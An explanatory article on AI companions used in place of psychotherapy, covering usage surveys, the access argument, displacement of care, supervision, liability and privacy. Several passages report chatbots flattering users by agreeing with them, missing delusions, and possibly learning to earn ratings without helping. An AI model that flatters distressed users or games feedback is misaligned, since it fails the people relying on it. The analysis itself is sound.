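# AI companions in place of therapy: benefits, risks and the problem of guaranteeing safe behaviour

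## What AI companions are and how people came to use them for therapy

An AI companion is a computer program that people talk to about their lives, feelings and troubles. Some users want company, while others seek help with distress they might once have taken to a psychotherapist. Some technologists would like everyone without a therapist to have constant access to such a program. Nearly all current AI companions run on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes replies by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. The products otherwise differ a good deal, so evidence about one often has little bearing on another.

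### Three kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, handles any topic, so the same program that drafts a cover letter will also answer someone who writes that they cannot stop crying. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, plays a lasting friend, partner or confidant, usually with a name and a steady personality. A therapy chatbot, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, delivers psychological treatment techniques. Therabot holds daily open-ended conversations that draw on a recognised form of talking therapy (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026, *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*).

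A therapy chatbot is one that its maker intends for therapy. In the United States, the label does not mean that a regulator has approved it. As of November 2026, the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

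Products can also fit more than one category. Character.AI is a companion platform on which users create their own personas. One persona, which is called "Licensed CBT Therapist" but has no licence, has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats, as Golden and Aboujaoude note. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, sorts uses by the human role that the chatbot fills and observes that people move between these roles in practice, so a person may treat ChatGPT as a therapist one week and a friend the next. It helps to distinguish the product, which determines the testing and safeguards behind a reply, from the role, which determines how much the person relies on it.

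### What a therapist does

Psychotherapy is treatment through structured conversation. It begins with an assessment, in which the therapist asks what is wrong, how long it has gone on, what else might explain it, and whether the person is in danger. The therapist then picks a method to suit the problem.

Many therapy chatbots copy cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the links between what people think, feel and do. For example, a man whose friend has not answered his message might conclude that she is tired of him, feel wretched, and stop writing to anyone, which leaves him lonelier and surer that he was right. A CBT therapist would have him write the thought down, rate how firmly he believes it, and list the evidence on each side. They would then agree on a test, such as inviting the friend for coffee, and discuss the result in the next session. Grohol stresses that the clinician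 challenges the distorted thought and asks the person to put up with the discomfort that follows. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which makes this kind of challenge less likely.

Therapy also depends on the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) used a six-item version for chatbots, in which users rate each statement from 1 to 7, giving a total between 6 and 42. A high total shows how the user feels about the chatbot, but doesn't show whether the chatbot is keeping track of the agreed goals.

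Lastly, a therapist takes responsibility for risk. According to Grohol, this involves repeated risk assessment, legally required reports, safety planning, and being able to bring in more help when a patient needs it. He argues that a general-purpose chatbot cannot check whether someone followed a safety plan or be held legally responsible for its advice. This part of therapy is the hardest to see in a transcript because most of it happens outside the conversation.

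### How researchers measure improvement

Most trials of chatbots rely on short symptom questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven items and a maximum score of 21. A score on either questionnaire is not a diagnosis. Golden and Aboujaoude warn that a PHQ-9 score may not mean the same thing if a chatbot paraphrases the questions in conversation, because researchers tested the questionnaire with fixed wording and order.

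A trial turns such scores into a result by comparing groups. In a hypothetical trial, 200 people start with an average PHQ-9 score of 16. Half use a chatbot for eight weeks. The other half form a waitlist control, which means they receive nothing during the trial and get the treatment afterwards. At the end, the chatbot group averages 11 and the waitlist group 14. The chatbot group improved by five points and the waitlist group by two, so one can credit the chatbot with three points of improvement.

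Whether three points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary from person to person. The effect size is the difference divided by that spread (the standard deviation). With a spread of 6 points, the effect size is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, which by convention counts as medium, while 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist group accounts for the improvement that time alone would have brought. As Golden and Aboujaoude point out about the Therabot trial, it does not account for the effects of expecting to get better or receiving daily attention. An effect of 0.5 against a waitlist also does not show how the chatbot would have compared with a therapist.

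### From ELIZA to language models

Automated therapy dates back to at least 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and turned them into questions. If a user mentioned trouble with their mother, for example, ELIZA would ask to hear more about her (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*). Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects a client's words back. This was a good choice because such a therapist can keep a conversation going without showing any knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum knew that the program understood nothing, and was surprised that users found it comforting.

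Some psychiatrists were more enthusiastic than Weizenbaum. In the same year, Kenneth Colby and colleagues suggested that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum came to oppose the whole idea, as Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) record in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. He explained why in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had assumed that one person helps another with emotional troubles partly by recognising those troubles from their own experience, and a computer has no such experience. This objection would also apply to a far more fluent program, which is why it has outlived ELIZA.

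For the next half-century, mental health chatbots mostly followed scripts. Woebot, which dates from 2017, led users through CBT exercises along decision trees, where each answer determined the next message. Staff could read every message the program could send, but people in distress write long, tangled messages that fit no branch, and users grew frustrated. According to Bernaerts and colleagues, reviews of scripted chatbots found mixed results, with some general reduction in depression and distress.

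After the language model GPT-3 was released in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, developers could offer chatbots that replied sensibly to almost anything. The makers of Woebot, a scripted chatbot, shut it down in 2025, which Golden and Aboujaoude attribute to regulatory uncertainty and a general preference for more adaptive systems. Wysa, which was also scripted, now combines generated text with a fixed framework. Developers who switched to generated text gained flexibility but could no longer read every reply in advance.

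### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, based on all the text so far. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which engineers call sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

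Suppose someone writes "I had another awful day" and only two tokens could begin the reply: "That", with a score of 2, and "What", with a score of 0. The usual rule makes each token's probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, "That" has a probability of about 88% and "What" about 12%. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are about 98% and 2%, so lowering the temperature makes "What" less likely but still possible.

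As the two replies continue, one becomes "That sounds exhausting" and the other "What happened?" Each token affects the scores for the next, so an early difference can lead to a different conversation. Two people who send identical messages may therefore receive different answers, and one good answer in a test is weak evidence that the next thousand will be good. Software that always chose the top-scoring token would remove the random draw, but a small change in the user's wording could still produce a different reply.

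Three things besides the latest message shape the scores:

- **Instructions.** The company that runs the chatbot places text ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might tell the model to act as a warm friend called Sam, or to give a crisis line's number when someone mentions self-harm. With different instructions, one model can serve as a general-purpose chatbot or as a companion.
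- **Conversation history.** The software feeds earlier messages back into the model each time the user writes. Models accept only a limited amount of text, so in a very long conversation the software may have to drop or condense the beginning.
- **Memory.** Many products save notes about the user, such as a sister's name or a recent bereavement, and insert them into later conversations.

All of these change the text that goes into the model, and therefore the probability of every possible reply, but not the model itself. If a user types the same sentence on the first day and again after three months of confiding in the companion, the model receives two different inputs.

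### How many people use chatbots this way

In November 2026 news outlets reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for mental health help (e.g. Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). The figure comes from an Israeli study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues. Their preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, gives the share as 29.3% of 584 adults, and 47% among those in severe distress. NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026) reports that the researchers surveyed an online panel in November 2025, that everyone in the sample had used a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini in the past year, and that a single request for emotional support, coping advice or mental health help was enough to count.

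Diel and colleagues found almost the same percentage in a very different group. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they surveyed adults with a diagnosed mental disorder on their first visit to a psychotherapy outpatient unit in Essen, Germany. Of the 812 patients who answered the question "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?", which covered their whole lives, 30.1% said yes. These patients were younger than those who said no, with an average age of about 35 compared with 44 (an effect size of 0.66). Among those who reported how often they had done so in the past three months, most said weekly or daily.

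Of the 197 users who answered the clinic's question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and about two-thirds of those 121 found it unhelpful. The researchers did not define "crisis", so the answers may cover anything from a bad break-up to a suicidal crisis.

GAO cites a figure of "nearly one-fifth" for Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025. This matches a national survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, which asked 1,009 young people in November 2025 whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% had, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. About one in twelve of all respondents sought such advice at least monthly. A year earlier, the same team had found 13.1% with a slightly differently worded question,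 so the share rose by almost half. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, puts the rise at 60%, which is what the rounded fractions "one in eight" and "one in five" would give.

Reviews usually put the share of users at between a quarter and a half. Diel, Torous and colleagues, for instance, give 24% to 48.7%. The estimates vary largely because different people answered the surveys and the surveys differed in what they counted as a yes.

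The highest figure in the range, 48.7%, comes from a sample of 499 Americans. All of them had an ongoing mental health condition and had already used a language model, according to AI PSYCH Portal's *AI PSYCH Cross-Cultural Comparison*, a site that compares the American and Israeli data. Such a group ought to produce a high number, but Grohol presents it as the share of people with mental health concerns who have turned to a language model. The lowest figure, 24%, comes from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a 2024 survey of US adults by Elizabeth Stade and colleagues, which balanced its sample by age, sex and race.

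Whether a percentage refers to all adults or only to chatbot users matters just as much. WBUR, a Boston radio station, reports a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 16% of all US adults had used AI for their mental health in the past year. This is far below the Israeli figure, but it includes the many adults who use no chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 49% of Americans said they use chatbots. Dividing 16 by 49 gives about a third of chatbot users. The two polls used separate samples, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the KFF and Israeli results describe similar behaviour.

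How respondents are recruited also seems to matter, though its effect is harder to isolate. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure than most, asking on how many days in a typical week people used AI to deal with mental health concerns. They still found that 35.2% used it on at least one day, well above Stade's 24%. Their 1,805 respondents were aged 18 to 49 and came from a commercial online panel, and they warn against treating the sample as nationally representative. The year between the two surveys may also explain some of the gap. Only 5.5% were heavy users, defined roughly as people who used AI daily or for long sessions several times a week.

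Differences in wording probably explain some of the strangest contrasts between surveys. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*), about a seventh of the figure for American youth. The surveys differ in country and age group, but also in how they describe the behaviour. A teenager who asks ChatGPT what to do after a fight with a friend has sought advice while sad or angry, but might never think of it as mental health support.

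McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, measured how much the results depend on the definition used. They ran an automated classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. When they required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. When any mental health content was enough, 4.90% did, a 23-fold difference. Neither figure is comparable with the survey results, because both count conversations instead of people. Someone who confides in one of their 300 chats a year would count as a "yes" in a survey, even though that chat is only a third of one percent of their conversations.

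This evidence suggests that about a quarter to a third of chatbot users have ever sought this kind of help, and that a much smaller group relies on it heavily. They usually use a general-purpose chatbot. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited 276 members of the Belgian public who had used chatbots for mental health support, and 239 of them named ChatGPT. Seven named Replika and two named Character.AI. Nobody named Woebot, Wysa or Tess, the therapy chatbots on which researchers had done most of their testing. This may be partly because those three are not available in Dutch.

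## The case for an AI companion for everyone who lacks a therapist

In *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* (Stratechery, 2025), Zuckerberg said that "everyone should probably have a therapist", meaning someone to talk to about whatever worries them. He said of people without a human therapist, "I think everyone will have an AI."

He did not expect this AI to replace anyone's friends, and thought it would be "additive" for many people. He described fairly modest uses. People already ask Meta AI, his company's chatbot, to help them rehearse a hard conversation with a boss or think through trouble with a girlfriend. More ambitious technologists want developers to train an AI on recordings of successful therapy until it can treat patients alone, perhaps as a face on a video call that responds to the patient's expression. That would need much stronger evidence than helping someone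 plan a conversation, which does not involve diagnosing or treating them.

The argument for both versions starts from the fact that most people who need mental health care get none. For them the alternative to a companion is no care, so the companion only has to leave them better off than they would have been alone, even if it doesn't match a good therapist. It also costs little, answers at any hour, and can keep notes on what the user has told it, and people tell it things they hide from each other. The models also keep improving, so today's faults are weak evidence about later systems.

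### How many people go without care

More than a billion people live with a mental disorder, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) news release *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). One of the WHO reports behind it, *World mental health today* (2025), cites an estimate that only 9% of people with depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. Even a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight visits for psychotherapy, counted as minimally adequate. The share who received this was 27% in high-income countries and under 5% in 90 countries.

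The median country has 13.5 mental health workers of any kind for every 100,000 people. High-income countries have about 67 and low-income countries about one. About a billion people, or one in eight worldwide, have a mental disorder. At that rate, 100,000 people would include about 12,500 with a disorder, or more than 900 per worker in the median country. Eight sessions a year for each of them would require over 7,000 sessions per worker, but a therapist who holds 25 sessions a week for 45 weeks provides 1,125. WHO notes that not everyone with a disorder needs treatment, so this rough estimate overstates the need. But it also overstates the supply, because 43% of these workers are nurses, and many nurses do not provide psychotherapy.

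Governments are not spending enough to close the gap. The median government spends 2% of its health budget on mental health, the same as in 2017. High-income countries spend up to $65 per person and low-income countries as little as $0.04, according to WHO. At $0.04 per person, a district of 100,000 people would have $4,000 a year for all its mental health care.

These figures are strong evidence that people need more help, but a companion app would not reach many of those who have the least. In 2024 only 27% of people in low-income countries were online, compared with 93% in high-income countries. The access argument is stronger for people who are online but lack adequate treatment. They include many people even in rich countries, where almost three-quarters of those with depression are not adequately treated.

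A shortage of therapists is only part of the reason people go untreated. *Most People Worldwide Lack Good Treatment for Mental Illness* (2025), a news report on a study led by the psychiatrist Daniel Vigo, says that about 93% of people with mental health or substance use problems lack adequate care. The study drew on surveys of nearly 57,000 people in 21 countries, and many of those affected did not recognise that they had a condition. National Elf Service's *Closing the care gap* describes the three stages the study separated: seeing any provider, getting a minimum amount of care, and getting care good enough for the person's needs. People drop out at every stage. Hiring more therapists would do little for someone who doesn't think anything is wrong. A general-purpose chatbot might do more, because that person may already be using it for something else and mention that they have not slept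 properly for a month.

### What a companion offers

Therapy is expensive because it takes a trained person's time. At $200 a session, a course of 14 sessions costs $2,800, and treating twice as many people takes about twice as many hours. A chatbot conversation costs so little that companies often give it away, but someone still has to pay for it. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that he expects Meta AI to recommend products and sell subscriptions eventually, so a company that offers a free companion may have a commercial interest in what its users do.

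Immediate answers matter a great deal to users. In the KFF (2026) poll that found 16% of US adults using AI for their mental health, 65% of people who used AI for health advice said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. A weekly therapy session lasts about an hour, and panic attacks often come between sessions.

A companion that remembers past conversations can also detect when a user describes a new manager in the words they once used for their father. Zuckerberg thinks Meta has an advantage here because Meta AI "just knows stuff about you from using our apps". That stored knowledge worries people who do not want an advertising company to keep what they confide. In the KFF poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools.

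The claim that people tell chatbots what they hide from humans has some support. McBain and colleagues found that most young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people.

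Proponents can fairly say that some of these people would otherwise have confided in nobody. But the finding is also worrying. According to a psychological theory that Varadarajan and colleagues discuss, the belief that one is a burden contributes to suicidal desire. People who tell only a chatbot about their despair get some relief, but they miss the chance to discover that a friend is glad they spoke up, which would be evidence against that belief. A companion could reduce this problem by helping the user work out what to say to a friend.

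### When the alternative is a short wait

Comparing an AI companion with no treatment is less apt where treatment is free and fairly quick. In England, adults with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to talking therapy without a diagnosis (NHS, *Talking therapies*, 2025). Among referrals that finished a course of treatment in June 2026, 85.2% had waited less than six weeks to start and 97.7% less than 18 weeks (NHS England, *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026*, 2026). Both figures exceed the official targets of 75% and 95%.

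They also make the service look somewhat better than it is. They cover only people who finished a course of treatment, and NHS England reports that just 36.2% of the referrals that ended that month had done so. They also measure the wait only to the first treatment appointment the person attends, so a long gap before the second would not show up. In an answer to Parliament, *Mental Health Services*, a junior health minister (Ahmed, 2026) put the mean wait for a first appointment at 21.5 days in 2024/25 and said that 118,988 referrals were still waiting for one at the end of 2025. The service received 158,140 new referrals in June 2026, so that queue amounts to about three weeks of referrals, which fits the average wait.

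For an English adult with ordinary depression, the alternative to a companion is often free therapy in about three weeks. Of the patients who met the threshold for a clinical case at the start and finished a course in June, 48.1% reliably recovered. A companion could help someone through the wait, but if it was just good enough to stop them from applying for therapy, it could leave them worse off, even if it was better than nothing.

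Waits can be far longer outside this service. NHS England's *Mental Health, Learning Disability and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27* counted 1,415,045 people waiting at the end of July 2026, though this includes people who want a dementia assessment or treatment for addiction. Of the children referred to community mental health services, 75,739 had been waiting for more than two years. Most English mental health services have no robust, mandatory access standards, as Andy Bell points out in Centre for Mental Health's *What the new mental health, learning disability and autism dashboard tells us* (2026). People with psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder usually need a family doctor to refer them for talking therapy.

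In England, the access argument therefore seems strongest for children and for people with severe conditions. But trials of therapy chatbots provide little evidence about severe cases, because Varadarajan and colleagues note that the trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions.

### Whether companions displace other care

A companion displaces care when using it stops someone from seeking help they would otherwise have found. Proponents tend to assume this is rare because most users have no other help available, but the surveys suggest a more mixed picture.

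In the KFF poll, 19% of people who used AI for health advice gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment. These answers cover physical as well as mental health, so they may understate the difficulty of finding a therapist.

Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for their mental health (30% against 14%). This supports the access argument, although uninsured people are also younger on average, which may explain part of the difference. But most American adults have insurance. The overall rate of use was 16%, which implies that about one adult in eight was uninsured and that roughly three-quarters of the people using AI for their mental health had insurance. Some of them may still have been unable to find a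 therapist who accepted it.

Most of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already receiving clinical care. Of those in care, 56% said AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought, as did 81% of those not in care. For 16.3% of the sample, AI was the only support. "Support" could mean a call to a sister as well as an appointment with a psychologist, and the survey excluded anyone who had never used AI for support. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that users would otherwise have had no support.

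In the KFF poll, 42% of people who used AI for mental health advice later saw a mental health professional. The poll doesn't show whether the chatbot sent many of them there or whether the other 58% gave up on proper care, because some of the 42% had already booked an appointment and some of the 58% never needed a professional. Seven percent of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional care, so at least some chatbots are acting as a route to treatment.

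According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.8% of young Americans receive counselling, about the same as the share who have asked a chatbot for advice. These may be mostly the same people or mostly different ones. A better test of whether companions draw people towards or away from therapy would give a random half of a large group access to one, then count how many in each half started therapy over the following year.

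Zuckerberg told Stratechery that he had once deferred too much to "so-called experts", and that when an expert calls something bad and its users call it good, the users are right nine times out of ten. Users do know things that experts don't, such as whether a conversation helped them get to sleep. In the KFF poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health advice were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. However, most of the Essen outpatients who had consulted a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful. More importantly, users cannot know what would have happened if they had called a therapist instead, and the access argument depends on that comparison.

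### Adding up the benefits and harms

Many proponents accept that AI companions will sometimes do serious harm, but argue that the total benefit outweighs the harm.

Suppose a million people use a companion for a year. Each ends up one point better on the PHQ-9, the 27-point depression questionnaire, than with no help. One in ten would otherwise have seen a therapist and improved by five points, but never goes because the companion seems good enough. One in 10,000 suffers grave harm, such as a suicide attempt, that would not have happened without the companion.

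The million users gain a million points in total. The 100,000 who missed out on therapy lose five points each, or 500,000 in total. That leaves a net gain of 500,000 points to weigh against grave harm to 100 people. If one grave harm counts for more than 5,000 points of relief, the companion does more harm than good.

The average net benefit per user is b − dt − hw, where:

- b is the gain from the companion compared with no help;
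- d is the share of users who would otherwise have had a therapist;
- t is the gain that the therapist would have brought;
- h is the rate of grave harm that the companion adds;
- w is the number of points that count as much as one grave harm.

The table starts with w at 2,000 and then changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Net result for a million users, in points |
|---|---|
| None | +300,000 |
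| The companion's benefit halves | −200,000 |
| The share who miss out on therapy doubles | −200,000 |
| Grave harm becomes ten times rarer | +480,000 |
| Grave harm counts for five times as much | −500,000 |

In this example, displacement matters as much as safety. If 20% of users would otherwise have had a therapist, the companion does no good overall, even if it never gravely harms anyone. Where almost nobody can get therapy, that share (d) is close to zero, so lost therapy offsets very little of the companion's benefit. The same product could therefore be worth offering in one country and not in another.

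The harm rate h has to be a net figure, which gives proponents one of their better replies. WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If a companion led to 100 suicide attempts among a million users but prevented 150, h would be negative and the case for the companion would be stronger. Prevented attempts are hard to count, but when a user dies after a long conversation, there is a transcript. A company may therefore be blamed for the 100 attempts and get no credit for preventing the 150, which gives it a reason to make its chatbot avoid the subject of suicide even when talking would help. Proponents still need evidence that companions prevent attempts on this scale.

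Some people reject this kind of sum because it allows enough tiny improvements to outweigh a death. Health services do accept such trade-offs when they offer a medicine with a rare but fatal side effect. But they normally test the medicine first, tell patients about the risk and keep monitoring for side effects. Anyone who defends companions by comparing them to medicine should want the same safeguards for them.

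### How much to expect from later models

The companion in the example never changes, whereas real ones get new models every few months. A fault in one model may be absent from the next. Early enthusiasts for AI therapy complained that chatbots forgot previous sessions, for instance, and many products now save notes. On this view, a society that rejected companions because of today's failures would give up a much larger benefit later.

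Old failures do seem to be weak evidence about new models, but the same is true of old successes. A trial that finds a companion safe and helpful has tested only one version, which the company may replace before the journal publishes the results. The prospect of better models is a good reason to keep developing and testing companions, but a much weaker reason to give everyone the current one.

Improvement also depends on what developers train for. One proposal is to label each recorded course of therapy a success or a failure and train the model to produce successes. But therapists who take on the sickest patients will have more failures, so a model could learn to copy therapists with easy caseloads. It can also take months to find out whether therapy worked. Users' ratings arrive within seconds, so they are much easier to train on, but a model could get better at earning them without getting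 better at treating depression.

### Whether cheap AI would weaken human services

The displacement objection also applies to governments. A health minister with a long waiting list and a tight budget might argue that a free companion already gives people on the list some support. That would ease the pressure to hire therapists and could make human care harder to get, even for people who never wanted a chatbot. In the formula, d would look small because few people could find a therapist, but the companion would have helped cause that shortage.

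Proponents can reply that governments were neglecting mental health long before chatbots could hold a conversation. They can also argue that if software handled milder problems, therapists would have more time for severe ones. That could work if a health service ran the companion and moved its therapists to severe cases. If people use a consumer app instead, the health service saves money only when they stop asking for treatment, and nothing obliges it to spend the savings on other patients.

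There are also other ways to reach people who have no therapist. WHO recommends training and supervising community workers to provide psychological counselling, along with self-help and better use of digital technology. In the UK, more than 150,000 additional people a year could have therapy if the government made better use of existing counsellors and psychotherapists, according to Healthcare Today's *Commissioning private therapists could help tackle treatment backlog* (2026). NHS Talking Therapies receives slightly more referrals than that in a month, so this would fall far short of giving everyone a therapist. But for those 150,000 people, a companion would have to be better than a therapist the government could have paid for, which is much harder than being better than nothing.

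## The case against replacement: supervised tools only, or human therapy only

Many people who oppose replacing therapists with AI still accept chatbots that are built for therapy, tested in trials and supervised by clinicians. They object to leaving a patient alone with one. The researchers who made Therabot take this view, as does the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. Other opponents hold that therapy is a relationship between people, so software cannot provide it, however well it performs. The best known is Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades.

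Suppose a chatbot relieves depression as well as a good therapist does, harms no more patients, keeps their secrets as safely, and has a maker that accepts legal responsibility for its mistakes. People who want supervised tools would have little left to object to, but Turkle would still say that it wasn't therapy.

### What supervision involves

In *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Dartmouth's announcement of the Therabot trial, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". When Therabot detected signs of high risk, such as suicidal thoughts, it offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Heinz's team also checked conversations and was ready to step in if a user was in danger or the software replied badly. His colleague Nicholas Jacobson said that more than 90% of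 an earlier version's responses had followed best practice. If even 5% of replies fall short, a user will get about five bad ones in every 100, which is a good reason to have a person monitor the conversations.

The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) is stricter, accepting chatbots only as an addition to "an ongoing therapeutic relationship" with a qualified professional. The APA wants a clinician to treat the patient, not just supervise the software as at Dartmouth. But almost three-quarters of the people who used Therabot in the trial were receiving no other treatment, and Jacobson wants to reach people outside the care system. The APA's rule would therefore do little for people without a therapist, the group at the centre of the access argument.

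Individual psychologists may be more flexible. In an April 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists, reported in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available. Only about 6% of those invited completed it, so the result may not represent the profession.

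Supervision also takes up the clinicians' time that a chatbot is supposed to save. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Therabot's users spent an average of six hours with it. If a clinician could read a transcript in a tenth of the time the patient spent on it, reading six hours of conversation from each of those 1,600 patients would take 960 hours. A therapist has roughly 1,125 hours a year for clients. Reading everything would therefore leave little time for therapy, so a service for everyone would need software to choose which conversations a clinician sees. Its safety would then depend on that software detecting the dangerous ones.

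Proponents of wider access can also argue that withholding a tested tool does not stop people from using untested ones. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in research studies, and Heinz couldn't say when or whether it would reach the market, according to Valley News (2026). People could already download untested apps that call themselves AI therapists.

### Clinical judgement

Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience, doubts that an app can assess a patient properly. He told Valley News that a new patient might have panic disorder, social anxiety, recurrent depression and an avoidant personality all at once. He relies partly on how patients behave as they talk, which a text-only app cannot detect.

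There is some evidence that chatbots are weak at tailoring treatment to individuals. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that researchers scored a chatbot's live sessions on a scale made for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but did not consistently adapt its CBT techniques to each user.

Older models also missed serious symptoms. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, sent language models ten messages that hinted at problems such as delusions or mania. One came from a person who said they were dead and wondered why everyone was treating them normally. All the models asked this person to say more, but none told them that they were alive. Overall, every model replied appropriately to less than 80% of the messages, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists.

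In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Dangers of AI in Mental Health Care*, Jared Moore rejected the usual reply that more data will fix these problems. The bigger and newer models in his study showed as much stigma towards people with mental illness as older ones. But the newest was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the models people use now. These problems are faults of particular systems, which a developer could in principle correct.

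The objection that chatbots can't read body language is also weaker than it looks. Later systems can take in voice and video, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that text-based therapy with a licensed therapist helps patients, though less than therapy in person. Crisis text lines also work without counsellors seeing anyone's face. If missing body language ruled out chatbots, it would rule out these services too.

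Some human therapists also have poor judgement. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, cites an argument that AI could make care more reliable by reducing the differences between practitioners. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the average chatbot with the best therapist. However, a blind spot in a popular model could affect millions of users, whereas a therapist's affects only their own patients.

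### Who is responsible for a mistake

Candido has a legal duty to act in his patients' best interests, and he says an app has no such duty. Licensed therapists must also follow a code of ethics, and a licensing board can discipline them. In the United States, a therapist whose client makes a credible threat against someone has a duty to warn or protect that person. Moore and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what a chatbot should do in this situation.

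In the essay *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026), two employees of an AI company, argue that the user feels understood by a single counsellor, but responsibility for the advice is spread across the model's designers, the company that offers it, regulators and the user. Each can blame the others if something goes wrong. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's survey of court records, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026. Courts had ruled on very few of these cases, so this doesn't mean the companies would have won.

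This argument depends on current law. A legislature could make companies pay for the harm their chatbots cause, or require them to employ clinicians who take over in an emergency. Either law would let users hold someone responsible, even though they could not hold the software itself responsible.

In Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist*, C. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the APA, describes chatbots as the next step after self-help books and internet searches. Nobody expects a self-help author to rescue a suicidal reader, and the author never finds out that a particular reader is in danger. A chatbot company, however, receives the message in which the user describes the danger. In this respect it is closer to a crisis text line, where staff can call for help. It seems reasonable to expect more from the company than from the author, because the company has been told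 about the emergency.

Accountability mainly gives patients somewhere to complain and lets a licensing board stop the worst practitioners. It does not make therapists good at their jobs, since a mediocre one can keep a licence for decades. Proponents of companions may reply that friends have no licence or legal duties either, and nobody thinks people should stop confiding in them. This is a good argument for a chatbot that acts as a friend, but not for one that treats depression.

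### Confidentiality

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned people against using ChatGPT as a therapist because of privacy concerns. Wright told Scientific American that chatbot companies had no legal obligation to protect what users tell them. A court could demand the chat logs, or a data breach could reveal a user's questions about their drinking to their employer. A court can also demand a therapist's records, but confidentiality laws and an ethics code limit what therapists may disclose.

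A company's privacy promises may also fail to survive its bankruptcy. Character.AI's maker went bankrupt in 2026, and Massachusetts's attorney general warned that a sale of the business or its assets raised serious concerns about users' privacy (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Users who confided in a character might not have considered that another company could buy their conversations.

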